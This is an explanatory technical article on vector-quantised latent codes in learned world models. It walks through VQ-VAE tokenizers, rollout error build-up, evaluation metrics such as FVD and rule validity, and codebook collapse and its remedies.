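# Vector-quantised latent codes in world models and their effect on prediction over time

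## World models, latents and rollouts

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states of an environment, such as a video game or the road ahead of a car, usually from an agent's actions. Camera images hold far more numbers than the prediction needs, so many world models first compress each observation into a smaller representation, called a latent, and predict the next latent from the earlier ones. Some use continuous latents, which are sets of real-valued vectors. Others use vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a finite codebook, and predict the index of that entry, called a token. Researchers disagree about which kind predicts better over long stretches of time. Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Orbis*, found continuous latents better for driving video, while Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026), in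 *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, found tokens better in two small games built for the comparison.

Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea from Craik to Richard Sutton's Dyna, a design from around 1990 in which an agent learns a model from real experience and plans with it in the same loop. The term "world model" caught on in deep learning after 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents inside simulations that a neural network had learned.

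Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey, write the general form as a probability distribution with learned parameters $\theta$. With a prime to mark the next time step, it is:

$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ and $o'$ the state and observation that follow, and $r$ a reward, which many video models leave out. State and observation differ whenever something is out of sight, such as a car around the corner. The model must then infer the state from past observations and actions.

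### What world models are for

An agent with a world model can test an action without taking it. In planning, a search procedure proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the procedure refines the sequences until the predicted outcome is close to the goal. The search calls the model many times for every decision, which is one reason to want small latents. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (2026) compresses each observation to 8 tokens to reduce the computation that planning needs.

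A second use is to train the agent inside the model. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret did this for Atari games with IRIS, described in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022). The agent collected about two hours of real play per game, and its policy (the rule that picks actions) learned only from sequences that the world model generated. IRIS beat the human reference score in 10 of 26 games, at the time the best result for a method that does not search ahead while playing. Later token models cover more complex settings; MineWorld (2025), for example, models Minecraft in real time.

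World models also generate interactive video. In Google DeepMind's Genie 4, a user describes a scene in text or images and then moves through it in real time. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). This drift is a nuisance for a player, but it can make the prediction useless to a planner, or to an engineer who wants to test a robot's policy in generated video before trying it on hardware.

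### One observation, from picture to prediction

Most latent world models have two parts, an encoder or tokenizer that compresses observations and a dynamics model that predicts the next latent from earlier latents and actions. One of the games in Parisot and colleagues' study is useful for illustrating how they work. It is a first-person 3D maze with plain colours and three yellow spheres that bounce off the walls.

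A frame from the maze is 64 pixels high and 64 wide, with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. The encoder, a small convolutional network, turns the frame into 64 vectors of 32 components, one for each column of the picture. The quantiser compares each vector with a codebook of 256 codewords and keeps only the index of the closest, so the frame becomes a row of 64 tokens. Each index takes 8 bits, so the row takes 512 bits, compared with 98,304 for the original frame at 8 bits per colour value.

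The dynamics model receives the tokens of the recent frames interleaved with the player's actions, here one joystick value for steering and one for forward speed. It predicts the 64 tokens of the next frame, which a decoder turns back into a picture. The encoder, quantiser and decoder together form the tokenizer, and the difference between a frame and its reconstruction is the tokenizer's distortion. A world model with continuous latents has no codebook, and its dynamics model predicts vectors instead of tokens.

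The decoder often plays no part in prediction. In *Token-World* (2026), a model for robot manipulation, the dynamics model and the robot's policy both work on latents, and the decoder only renders images for people. The dynamics model in IRIS also ran on tokens alone, but the agent chose its actions from the decoded images, so the agent had no access to information the tokenizer had lost.

### Rollouts, and why good single steps are not enough

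To predict more than one frame ahead, the model uses its own output as input. It predicts the next frame, adds it to the context, and repeats. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. The context has a fixed length, so Orbis, for example, drops the oldest frame each time it adds a new one.

World models are usually trained with teacher forcing, where each example pairs a true history with the true next frame. The model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, whereas in a rollout it must.

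Suppose the player in the maze stands still while a sphere crosses the view. Suppose also that the dynamics model predicts the next frame correctly 98 times in 100 (an invented figure) when its input is real, and that its typical mistake is to drop the sphere. At the first step, the sphere vanishes in 2 rollouts out of 100. In those 2, the newest input frame at the second step shows an empty corridor, so the model naturally predicts another empty corridor. That prediction can be reasonable given its input and still be wrong about the maze. At the same step, 2 per cent of the rollouts that were still correct also go wrong, leaving about 96 in 100. After fifty steps, $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 in 100, are still correct.

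This calculation is rough. The real decline could be steeper, because spheres never vanish in mid-view in the training data and networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar input. It could also be more gradual, because some errors disappear during the rollout, and rounding to a codeword might remove a small one before it spreads.

*PAN* (2025) scored several models for consistency over nine rounds of generation and found that strength in a single step did not predict stability. PAN's own score fell from 87.0 to 69.9, while the worst performers lost about two thirds of their initial score. In *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), training on short rollouts instead of single steps raised the success rate of planning towards distant goals from 48 to 92 per cent. With a simpler planner, success rose from 32 per cent for one-step training to 69 per cent for five-step rollouts, but was only 37 per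 cent for ten-step rollouts.

Teacher forcing also has advantages. *Orbis 2* (Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with diffusion forcing, which adds a separate amount of noise to each training frame and was designed to keep long rollouts stable. Diffusion forcing gave richer internal representations, but teacher forcing gave more stable rollouts. The final model used diffusion forcing for pretraining and teacher forcing for fine-tuning.

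### Generating the next frame

The parts of a frame must agree with one another. If a sphere spans two columns of the maze, it should appear in both, so it matters how the dynamics model fills in the frame.

**Token by token.** The model predicts the tokens in a fixed order, each one conditional on the context $C$ (the recent frames and actions) and on the tokens already in place. For the 64 tokens of a maze frame, the probability of the whole frame is a product of 64 factors:

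$$P(z_1, \dots, z_{64} \mid C) = P(z_1 \mid C) \times P(z_2 \mid C, z_1) \times \cdots \times P(z_{64} \mid C, z_1, \dots, z_{63})$$

At each position, the network assigns a probability to every codeword, and the program either samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). Generating a frame of 64 tokens takes 64 passes through the network.

Masked generation trains a model to fill in a randomly hidden subset of a frame's tokens from the visible ones. To generate a frame, the model starts with all tokens hidden, predicts them all at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and repeats with the rest. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) needs 12 passes to generate 64 tokens this way. Each pass predicts the hidden tokens separately, so two tokens fixed in the same pass may not fit together.

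**Flow matching** is the usual choice for continuous latents. Training blends a true latent $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x^\tau = (1-\tau)x + \tau\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x$, which points from data to noise. Generation starts from pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and follows the velocity backwards to $\tau = 0$ in small steps. Orbis uses 30 steps.

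The type of latent and the way of filling in the frame are separate choices, though they are often made together. Parisot and colleagues also built a model that runs flow matching one patch at a time, to find out which choice caused a difference in results.

### Measuring prediction over time

Per-step error is the test that takes the least compute. It compares the predicted next frame with the real one, for example by the share of pixels with exactly the right colour, or by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio; higher is better). The model always receives real input, so the test cannot detect errors that arise only in rollouts. Per-step error can also rise because of harmless losses of information. In the maze, Parisot and colleagues' models with the lossy 256-entry codebook had lower next-frame colour accuracy than those with a lossless code. Over 64-step rollouts, however, they stayed competitive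 in overall video quality and in predicting whether each pixel showed wall, sphere or background. When more than one future is possible, a per-step comparison also counts a legitimate alternative as an error.

The usual measure of overall video quality is the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD. A pretrained network converts real and generated videos into feature vectors, and FVD compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two groups:

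$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FVD is better. Because FVD compares groups of videos, a generated video does not have to match any particular real one. But a single FVD for a whole rollout makes models that start well look better than they are, partly because the rollout begins with real frames that both groups share. Researchers therefore compute FVD over successive time windows, which last four seconds in Orbis and three seconds in *WALL-SS* (2026), whose rollouts last up to a minute. Mittal and colleagues summarise the windows with the FVD-slope, which is the last window's FVD minus the first's, divided by one less than the number of windows. A model that is equally bad in every window has a slope of zero, so the slope should be reported with the average FVD. *WorldProbe* (2026) reports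 both the average and the slope of its own quality scores. In its results, ABot-World had lower average visual quality than LingBot-World v2, and its quality fell more than five times as fast.

Computing FVD over windows does not fix its other weakness. FVD's feature network was trained to recognise human actions, and Mousakhan and colleagues found it insensitive to how a scene evolves and how the camera car moves. They saw generated cars slide sideways or jitter, which FVD detected poorly, so they added a separate comparison of the cars' paths.

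Researchers who know the rules of an environment can check predictions against them. Parisot and colleagues did so in their other game, a version of Pac-Man on an 8 × 8 grid with ghosts that move at random. Their checker accepts any ghost move the rules permit and rejects, for instance, a second Pac-Man or a wall that disappears. Transition validity is the share of single steps that pass. Rollout validity at horizon $h$ is the share of rollouts with no violation in their first $h$ steps, so a rollout that breaks a rule once stays invalid at all longer horizons, as in the example of the vanishing sphere.

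Validity does not measure whether a model gives each legal move the right probability. A model whose ghosts always turned left where a left turn was legal would have a perfect score. So the team also measured total variation, a distance between the predicted and true distributions of ghost positions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At the largest training budget, a masked token model with sampling scored 0.67. A whole-frame flow-matching model did better, at 0.34, although it broke the rules more often. Such checks need a simple environment, and the team could not apply the same test to its own maze, where the player sees only part of the scene and the actions are continuous.

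Planning success is the measure closest to practical use, and it can expose a model that ignores actions. *Nano World Models* (2026) trained the same design on three kinds of latent for a task of pushing a block to a target. With two of them, the model's predictions barely depended on the action and planning failed completely. But the success rate also depends on the planner. In *An Empirical Study of World Model Quantization*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged model on a navigation task and got 48 per cent success with no refinement of the plan and 94 per cent after five rounds. In *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), a model trained on variable-length predictions reached 68 per cent on a distant-goal task where a one-step model reached 36 per cent. However, the 68 per cent is the best result from three planners, picked afterwards for each setting, so some of the gain may come from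 that choice.

### Two meanings of "quantisation"

Fu and colleagues' title invites a confusion, because the quantisation they study has nothing to do with codebooks. They take a finished model and store its weights, and in some tests its activations (the numbers that pass between layers), in fewer bits. Each number $x$ becomes an integer by division by a scale $s$, rounding, a shift $z$ and a cut-off at the largest value that $b$ bits can hold:

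$$Q(x) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\lfloor x/s \rceil + z,\ 0,\ 2^b - 1\right)$$

Quantising a world model's weights is meant to save memory and time. On the navigation task, 8-bit weights did as well as full precision. With 4-bit weights, the success rate after fifty rounds of planning ranged from 42 to 94 per cent depending on the method, and with 3-bit weights it never exceeded 14 per cent.

Quantising the latents changes what the model predicts. During training, the dynamics model learns to choose among the entries of a codebook, and its weights can stay at full precision. DINO-WM, the model in Fu and colleagues' experiments, predicts the continuous features of a pretrained vision network, so even its 3-bit version has no codewords or tokens. The maze tokens take 8 bits each, whether the network that predicts them stores its weights in 8 bits or 32.

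## How vector quantisation turns an observation into tokens

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which built vector quantisation, already an established method in signal processing, into a neural network. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from a smaller intermediate representation. In a VQ-VAE, that representation is a grid of tokens. Many tokenizers in later world models are variations on this design.

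### From encoder output to codeword

Let $z_e(x)$ be one of the vectors that the encoder produces from an image $x$, with $D$ components. The codebook holds $K$ codewords $e_1, \dots, e_K$, also with $D$ components, and all positions in the grid share it. In these symbols, the lookup of the nearest codeword is:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert^2, \qquad z_q(x) = e_k$$

The index $k$ is the token, and the decoder builds a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the codewords $z_q(x)$.

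Suppose a codebook has four codewords, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the encoder outputs the vector (0.9, 0.2). The vector's squared distance to (1,0) is $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.2-0)^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. Its squared distances to the other codewords are 0.85 for (0,0), 1.45 for (0,1) and 0.65 for (1,1). The quantiser therefore picks (1,0), with a squared error of 0.05.

The vector (0.6, 0.4) also maps to (1, 0), with a larger error of 0.32. After the lookup, the decoder and the dynamics model cannot distinguish it from (0.9, 0.2) using this token alone. The neighbouring tokens may still encode the difference, which the decoder can use because it receives the whole grid. Van den Oord and his co-authors note that the encoder and decoder can make the meaning of one token depend on the tokens before it.

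### Counting the bits

Choosing one of $K$ codewords takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so an observation of $T$ tokens takes

$$R = T \log_2 K$$

Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, treat this figure as a budget that must be equal for two quantisers to be compared fairly.

A 256 × 256 colour image with 8 bits per colour value takes 1,572,864 bits. If a tokenizer turns it into a 16 × 16 grid of tokens, each chosen from 1,024 codewords, then each token takes 10 bits. The 256 tokens take 2,560 bits in total, about 614 times fewer than the image.

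Codeword length does not affect the number of bits. A codeword with 256 components takes the same 10 bits as one with 8, because the decoder already has the codebook and needs only the index. Doubling the codebook size adds one bit per token, or 256 bits for this image, while doubling the number of tokens doubles the total. So 512 tokens from 1,024 codewords and 256 tokens from 1,048,576 codewords both take 5,120 bits. Their quality may still differ, and so does the dynamics model's task. With 512 tokens it makes twice as many predictions per frame, while with 256 it chooses among about a million classes for each token.

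The formula also gives an upper limit on the information the tokens carry. They carry less if some codewords appear far more often than others, and a codeword that never appears adds none.

### Training through a rounding step

A neural network learns from gradients, which the training program computes by working backwards from the output to find how a slight change to each parameter would change the loss. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. But if the encoder's output changes slightly from (0.9, 0.2), the lookup still returns the codeword (1, 0), so the reconstruction stays the same and the derivative is zero. Without a substitute for this derivative, the encoder would learn nothing from the reconstruction error.

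The VQ-VAE gets around this with the straight-through gradient: the program copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as though no lookup had taken place between them. In code this takes one line, using an operator $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$ (stop-gradient) that leaves a value unchanged but blocks any gradient from flowing back through it:

$$z_q = z_e + \mathrm{sg}[e_k - z_e]$$

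The decoder's input is computed as $z_e + \mathrm{sg}(e_k - z_e)$, where $z_e$ is the encoder's output, $e_k$ is the selected codebook vector and $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks gradients. In the forward pass, the two $z_e$ terms cancel and the decoder receives $e_k$. In the backward pass, gradients flow only through the first $z_e$, so they reach the encoder's output unchanged.

Suppose the reconstruction in the example would improve if the second component of the decoder's input were larger. The copied gradient then increases the second component of the encoder's vector, perhaps changing the vector from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.4). The decoder still receives (1, 0), because that is still the nearest codeword. Once the second component passes 0.5, the nearest codeword becomes (1, 1) and the token changes.

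The copied gradient is approximate, because the program computes it at the codeword and applies it at the encoder's vector. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, show that the error is at most the distance between the two points multiplied by a measure of how sharply the loss curves there. A codebook that fits the encoder's outputs closely therefore gives the encoder more accurate gradients. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the estimate as biased but effective.

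The complete training loss has a reconstruction term, a codebook term and a commitment term. With squared error for the reconstruction, it is:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2$$

The reconstruction term $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. It cannot train the codebook, because the copied gradient bypasses the codewords.

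The codebook term $\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e_k \rVert^2$ pulls the chosen codeword towards the encoder's vector. The commitment term applies the stop-gradient to the codeword instead, so the encoder's vector moves towards the codeword. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing while the codewords grew too slowly to keep up. Van den Oord and colleagues set the commitment term's weight $\beta$ to 0.25 and saw little difference for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

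In the example, one gradient step of size 0.1 on the codebook term moves the codeword from (1,0) to (0.98, 0.04). If the encoder's vector could move freely, the same step on the commitment term would take it from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.905, 0.19). The codeword moves four times as far because $\beta$ is a quarter.

The training loss of an ordinary variational autoencoder also includes a term that keeps the encoder's probabilities over latents close to a fixed reference distribution. In a VQ-VAE, this term is the constant $\log K$ and has no effect on training, because the encoder always picks one codeword with certainty and the reference distribution gives all $K$ codewords equal weight.

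### Updating the codebook with moving averages

If the encoder stood still, the best place for a codeword would be the mean of the vectors that map to it, as in k-means clustering. The appendix to the VQ-VAE paper gives an update that aims for this mean directly and replaces the codebook term. For each codeword $i$ the program keeps a running count $N_i$ and a running sum $m_i$. When a batch brings $n_i$ new vectors $z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,n_i}$ to that codeword, the program computes:

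$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\, n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma) \sum_j z_{i,j}, \qquad e_i = \frac{m_i}{N_i}$$

"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" suggested a decay rate of $\gamma = 0.99$ for the moving-average update, although its reported experiments used the codebook term instead. At that setting the codebook changes slowly. A codeword with a running count of 10 that receives two new vectors moves about 0.2 per cent of the way to their mean. If a codeword receives no vectors, its count and its sum shrink by the same factor, so it does not move.

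One could also train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it, and run k-means once on its outputs. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, ask why this isn't standard practice, since it would take less computing. They suspect that the quantiser stops the autoencoder from simply copying its input, but know of no study that has examined the question.

### The second stage: a model of the tokens

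The tokenizer's training loss does not capture which tokens tend to occur together. After training the tokenizer, van den Oord and his co-authors fitted a separate model to its tokens. For images they used PixelCNN, a convolutional network that predicts a grid one position at a time, and for sound they used the similar WaveNet. They left joint training of the two stages for later research.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN*, trained a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict image tokens. Their tokenizer turned an image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, which they read row by row as a sequence of 1,024. The Transformer learns a vector from scratch for each of the 8,192 possible tokens and adds a vector for the position. It predicts the tokens one by one, and its loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the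 probability it gave to the true token. Yu and colleagues put most of their computing power into the Transformer stage, and their largest Transformer had 1.7 billion parameters.

A world model predicts from actions as well as observations. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a million transitions from random walks in small grid worlds and trained a VQ-VAE on the images. They then froze the VQ-VAE and trained a dynamics model on its tokens and the agent's actions, using a cross-entropy loss. Freezing the VQ-VAE gives the dynamics model a fixed target, since a given image always has the same tokens.

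The second-stage model works only from the tokens, so a better tokenizer can improve its results even if the model is otherwise unchanged. In *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*, Chang, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained an existing image generator on tokens from their improved tokenizer. The generator's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the still-image counterpart of FVD, fell from 3.39 to 2.07.

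### The DeepMind Lab experiments

The 2017 paper was also the first to use VQ-VAE codes to predict an environment. The environment was DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes and rooms that an agent sees in first person. Each 84 × 84 pixel colour frame took 169,344 bits. The tokenizer turned it into a 21 × 21 grid of tokens from 512 codewords, which took 3,969 bits, about 43 times fewer. The team reported that the reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals.

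A second VQ-VAE, trained on top of the 21 × 21 grid, compressed the frame much further, to three tokens, each from its own codebook of 512. At 9 bits each, the tokens take up 27 bits, 6,272 times fewer than the frame. The decoder of this second VQ-VAE was a PixelCNN, which is powerful enough to generate a plausible grid without the latents. With such a decoder, a variational autoencoder usually learns to ignore its latents, a failure known as posterior collapse. But the VQ-VAE did use its three tokens. The reconstructions kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls, while the PixelCNN made up the fine texture.

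The 27-bit code represented single still frames. In a separate prediction experiment, the model received six frames and generated the next ten for a given sequence of actions. The two published examples each repeated a single action, "move forward" in one and "move right" in the other. The model generated the tokens for all ten frames before the decoder turned any of them into images, so it predicted entirely in latent space. Van den Oord and his co-authors saw no loss of visual quality and judged that the local geometry stayed correct.

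By today's standards, the VQ-VAE paper gives weak evidence about long prediction. The model predicted ten steps ahead, the published result is two short sequences that the team judged by eye, and no model with continuous latents was run on the same task. The paper compared the VQ-VAE numerically with continuous latents only on small still images, where the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per colour value and a continuous variational autoencoder needed 4.51 (lower is better). An earlier method for discrete latents needed 5.14.

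### Codebook collapse

A VQ-VAE often uses only a small part of its codebook. This problem is called codebook collapse and is unrelated to posterior collapse, which did not occur in the DeepMind Lab experiment. In tests by Fang, Guo and colleagues on ImageNet photographs, a plain VQ-VAE with 16,384 codewords used 2.5 per cent of them, or about 410. With 100,000 codewords it used 0.4 per cent, and the reconstructions were no better.

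This happens because the update rule moves only the codewords that the quantiser chooses. In the earlier example, with four codewords at the corners of the unit square, if training shifts all the encoder's outputs one unit to the right, every output is then nearest to either (1,0) or (1,1). Those two codewords receive updates and follow the data, while (0,0) and (0,1) stay where they are. Each token can now distinguish only two cases, so it carries at most 1 bit instead of 2.

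Lu and colleagues attribute collapse to this encoder drift during training. If they are right, larger batches should help, because more codewords then receive an update at each step, and in their tests reconstruction did improve with batch size. Larger batches can help training for other reasons too, so the tests do not establish that drift causes collapse.

Yu and colleagues had blamed poor initial codewords, while Fang, Guo and colleagues point to a mismatch between the distributions of the codewords and the encoder's outputs. These explanations are compatible, since codewords may start far from the encoder's outputs or end up far from them when the outputs shift. In a simulation by Fang, Guo and colleagues, the codewords lay in one disc and the data points in another of the same size. The data used 2 per cent of the codewords when the discs were far apart and all of them when the discs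 overlapped completely.

Researchers measure collapse in two ways. The usage rate is the share of codewords that the quantiser chooses at least once. Perplexity also takes account of how evenly it chooses them. If $p_k$ is the share of vectors that map to codeword $k$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Perplexity equals the number of codewords, $K$, when all of them are equally common and 1 when every vector is assigned to the same codeword. If one of four codewords is assigned 97 per cent of the vectors and the others 1 per cent each, the usage rate is 100 per cent but the perplexity is only about 1.2. The plain VQ-VAE with 16,384 codewords had a perplexity of 361 on ImageNet, which corresponds to about 8.5 bits per token instead of the nominal 14.

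Usage rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the number of test images. Yu and colleagues, for instance, counted the codewords that appear in each batch of 256 test images and averaged over the batches.

### Remedies for collapse

One standard remedy for low codebook usage is to look up codewords in a space with few dimensions. Yu and colleagues projected the encoder's vector down to a short one, found the nearest codeword and projected that codeword back up. They also scaled the vectors and codewords to length one, so that only direction affects the match. With 8,192 codewords, usage was 4 per cent at 256 dimensions and 96 per cent at 8. Without the scaling, it fell to 2 per cent. At 4 dimensions, usage stayed at 96 per cent, but reconstruction became much worse.

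Chang and colleagues cite the same pattern in a later tokenizer with 16,384 codewords, which used 97 per cent of its codebook when the codes had 8 dimensions and 0.29 per cent when they had 256. Low-dimensional codes can still leave much of a large codebook unused, however. Lu and colleagues tested a tokenizer with three-dimensional normalised codes on 30,000 photographs of faces, and it used all of 1,024 codewords but only 34 per cent of 8,912. *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024) had also found that usage declines with this method, and with moving averages, as the codebook grows.

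Another remedy is to reset dead codewords to positions near the data. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, initialised codewords to encoder outputs from random training images. They counted each codeword's assignments over the last ten batches and replaced any codeword that was assigned too rarely with an average of recent encoder outputs. Resets improved both the single-level and the two-level tokenizer they tested on ImageNet. Cutting the codeword dimension from 64 to 16 while enlarging the codebook to match helped further.

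In later tests with all the remedies in place and 8,192 codewords, dimension no longer had much effect between 8 and 128, where PSNR was 35.3 and 35.1 respectively. Below 8 dimensions, reconstruction quality dropped sharply.

Fang, Guo and colleagues compared their method with a reset method and the moving average. Their method adds a loss that matches the mean and covariance of the codewords to those of the encoder's outputs. Each model turned an ImageNet picture into 256 tokens.

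| Method | Usage, 16,384 codewords | Usage, 50,000 | Usage, 100,000 | PSNR, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VQ-VAE | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 24.43 |
| Moving average | 14.5% | 16.8% | 3.0% | 25.13 |
| Resetting codewords | 22.2% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 24.95 |
| Matching distributions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.88 |

The moving average did much better in Lu and colleagues' tests, using the whole codebook at every size they tried. Their codebooks were smaller, with at most 8,912 codewords, and they set the initial codewords by k-means, which puts them where the data are. Fang, Guo and colleagues also tested faces and got 14 per cent usage with 16,384 codewords, so the type of image does not explain the gap. Codebook size is the more likely reason. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) varied the codebook from 1,024 to 65,536 codewords,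 and usage with the moving average dropped sharply at the large sizes.

A third common remedy is an entropy penalty. It treats the distances to the codewords as scores, turns them into probabilities $p(k \mid z)$ for each encoder vector $z$, and adds this term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(p(\cdot \mid z))\big] - H\big(\mathbb{E}_z[p(\cdot \mid z)]\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is high when probabilities are spread out. The loss falls when each vector clearly belongs to one codeword and when the batch as a whole spreads evenly over the codebook. The main comparisons by Lu and colleagues and by Fang, Guo and colleagues do not include this penalty, so they do not measure its effect on its own.

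The most successful recent methods update the whole codebook at every training step, including codewords that no vector was assigned to. One way is to pass the codewords through a small trainable network, so that updating the network shifts all of them. Lu and colleagues did this with a small Transformer and kept practically all the codewords in use.

Chang and colleagues found that a single linear layer reached full usage with 16,384 codewords, but usage fell substantially when they lowered the learning rate towards the end of training. Lowering the rate helps because each update moves the codewords towards the encoder's previous output, and smaller steps reduce the harm from this delay. A stronger network kept every codeword in use throughout training, even with 262,144 codewords. After training, they stored the final codewords and discarded the network, so it does not slow the tokenizer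 in use.

Once collapse was prevented, longer codewords improved reconstruction. Chang and colleagues found that rFID, the FID between images and their reconstructions, improved from 1.71 with 4-dimensional codewords to 1.30 with 256-dimensional ones. Short codewords therefore seem to help mainly by avoiding collapse, and a tokenizer that avoids it by other means can do better with longer ones.

Full usage does not guarantee good reconstructions. Lu and colleagues' moving-average model used all 64 of its 64-dimensional codewords but had an rFID of 159, while most other methods at the same size scored between 23 and 25. Chang and colleagues had full usage with and without the falling learning rate, but rFID was 1.30 with it and 2.61 without. Fang, Mou and colleagues give the theoretical reason. Under mild conditions, a codebook with the lowest possible quantisation error (the mean squared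 distance between vectors and their codewords) uses every codeword, but a codebook that uses every codeword need not have a low error. If half the vectors lie at 0 and half at 1, codewords at 0.4 and 0.6 are both used but leave a squared error of 0.16, while codewords at 0 and 1 leave none.

Quantisation error is also a flawed score because it depends on the scale of the latents. If an encoder's outputs and the codebook are both shrunk tenfold, the squared error falls a hundredfold, but just as much information is lost. Fang, Mou and colleagues therefore insist on testing quantisers on the same latents with the same number of bits. Reconstruction quality is a safer measure for comparing tokenizers that each have their own encoder.

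Except for Reyhanian and Wiskott, every team that compared these remedies was presenting its own method, and found that it performed better. All the comparisons used still images. They show that fuller codebooks can give better reconstructions and, in Chang and colleagues' case, better generated images, but none of the teams tested rollouts.

### Learned codebooks and categorical latents

Categorical latents are also discrete, but they use no codebook or distances. The encoder outputs one score per class, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws a class from them. If the scores for four classes are 0.2, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.11, 0.70, 0.03 and 0.16, so the program draws the second class about 70 per cent of the time. When it does, the latent is the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0, 0), with a one in the position of the chosen class.

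The layer that receives the one-hot vector multiplies it by a weight matrix, which selects one column of the matrix. That column acts as a codeword, but it learns from the reconstruction error like any other weight, so the loss needs no codebook or commitment term. Sampling a class blocks gradients, as the codebook lookup does. Some models therefore copy the gradient straight through to the probabilities, while others train with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation that gradually sharpens into a discrete choice. Every class's score receives a gradient at each step, so a class cannot stop being updated the way an unchosen codeword does, although it can still go unused.

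In a model with categorical latents, the encoder needs one output per class, so a choice among 1,024 classes takes 1,024 outputs, whereas a codebook lookup can use a vector of 8 numbers. Such models, including the Dreamer agents, therefore tend to describe each frame with several variables that have few classes each.

The literature often calls both VQ-VAE tokens and sampled categorical latents "discrete representations", and Meyer and colleagues treat VQ-VAE tokens as one-hot vectors too. A dynamics model handles the two in much the same way, by predicting probabilities over classes. They differ in how an observation gets its class. A trained VQ-VAE always gives the same frame the same tokens, while a model that samples categorical latents can give it different ones on different passes.

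## How the choice of codebook changes what can be predicted

A tokenizer with more codewords, or with more tokens per frame, keeps more of each observation but makes the dynamics model's task harder. Suppose a model predicts each token correctly with probability 0.999 (an invented figure) and its errors are independent. It would then get every token right in about 94% of frames with 64 tokens, but only 77% of frames with 256 tokens. A larger codebook makes each token harder to predict, because the model must choose among more classes and each appears less often in training.

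Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, measured this difficulty with the cross-entropy loss, counted in bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave one eighth costs 3 bits. For a frame of $T$ tokens the total is:

$$\text{cost} = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log_2 P(z_i \mid \text{context and tokens already in place})$$

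The compression cost is the size of the file produced by using the model to compress the tokens losslessly. A model that assigns equal probability to each of $K$ codewords needs $\log_2 K$ bits per token.

Whether a larger codebook makes tokens harder to predict depends on what the extra codewords record. If they record the exact shade of a wall that has not changed since the last frame, the model can copy the shade, and its prediction loss barely rises. If they record camera noise, the loss rises by the full amount of information in the recorded noise, because past frames do not predict it. Low loss alone does not make a tokenizer useful, since one that gives every frame the same tokens has zero prediction loss but cannot distinguish one frame from another.

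### Codebook size

*Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023), which introduced the video tokenizer MAGVIT-v2, compared codebook sizes on ImageNet photographs at 128 × 128 pixels. With ordinary vector quantisation, reconstructions improved as the codebook grew, but the images that a masked-generation model produced from the tokens improved at first and then got worse. This may be why most token-based image generators of the time had between 1,000 and 8,000 codewords.

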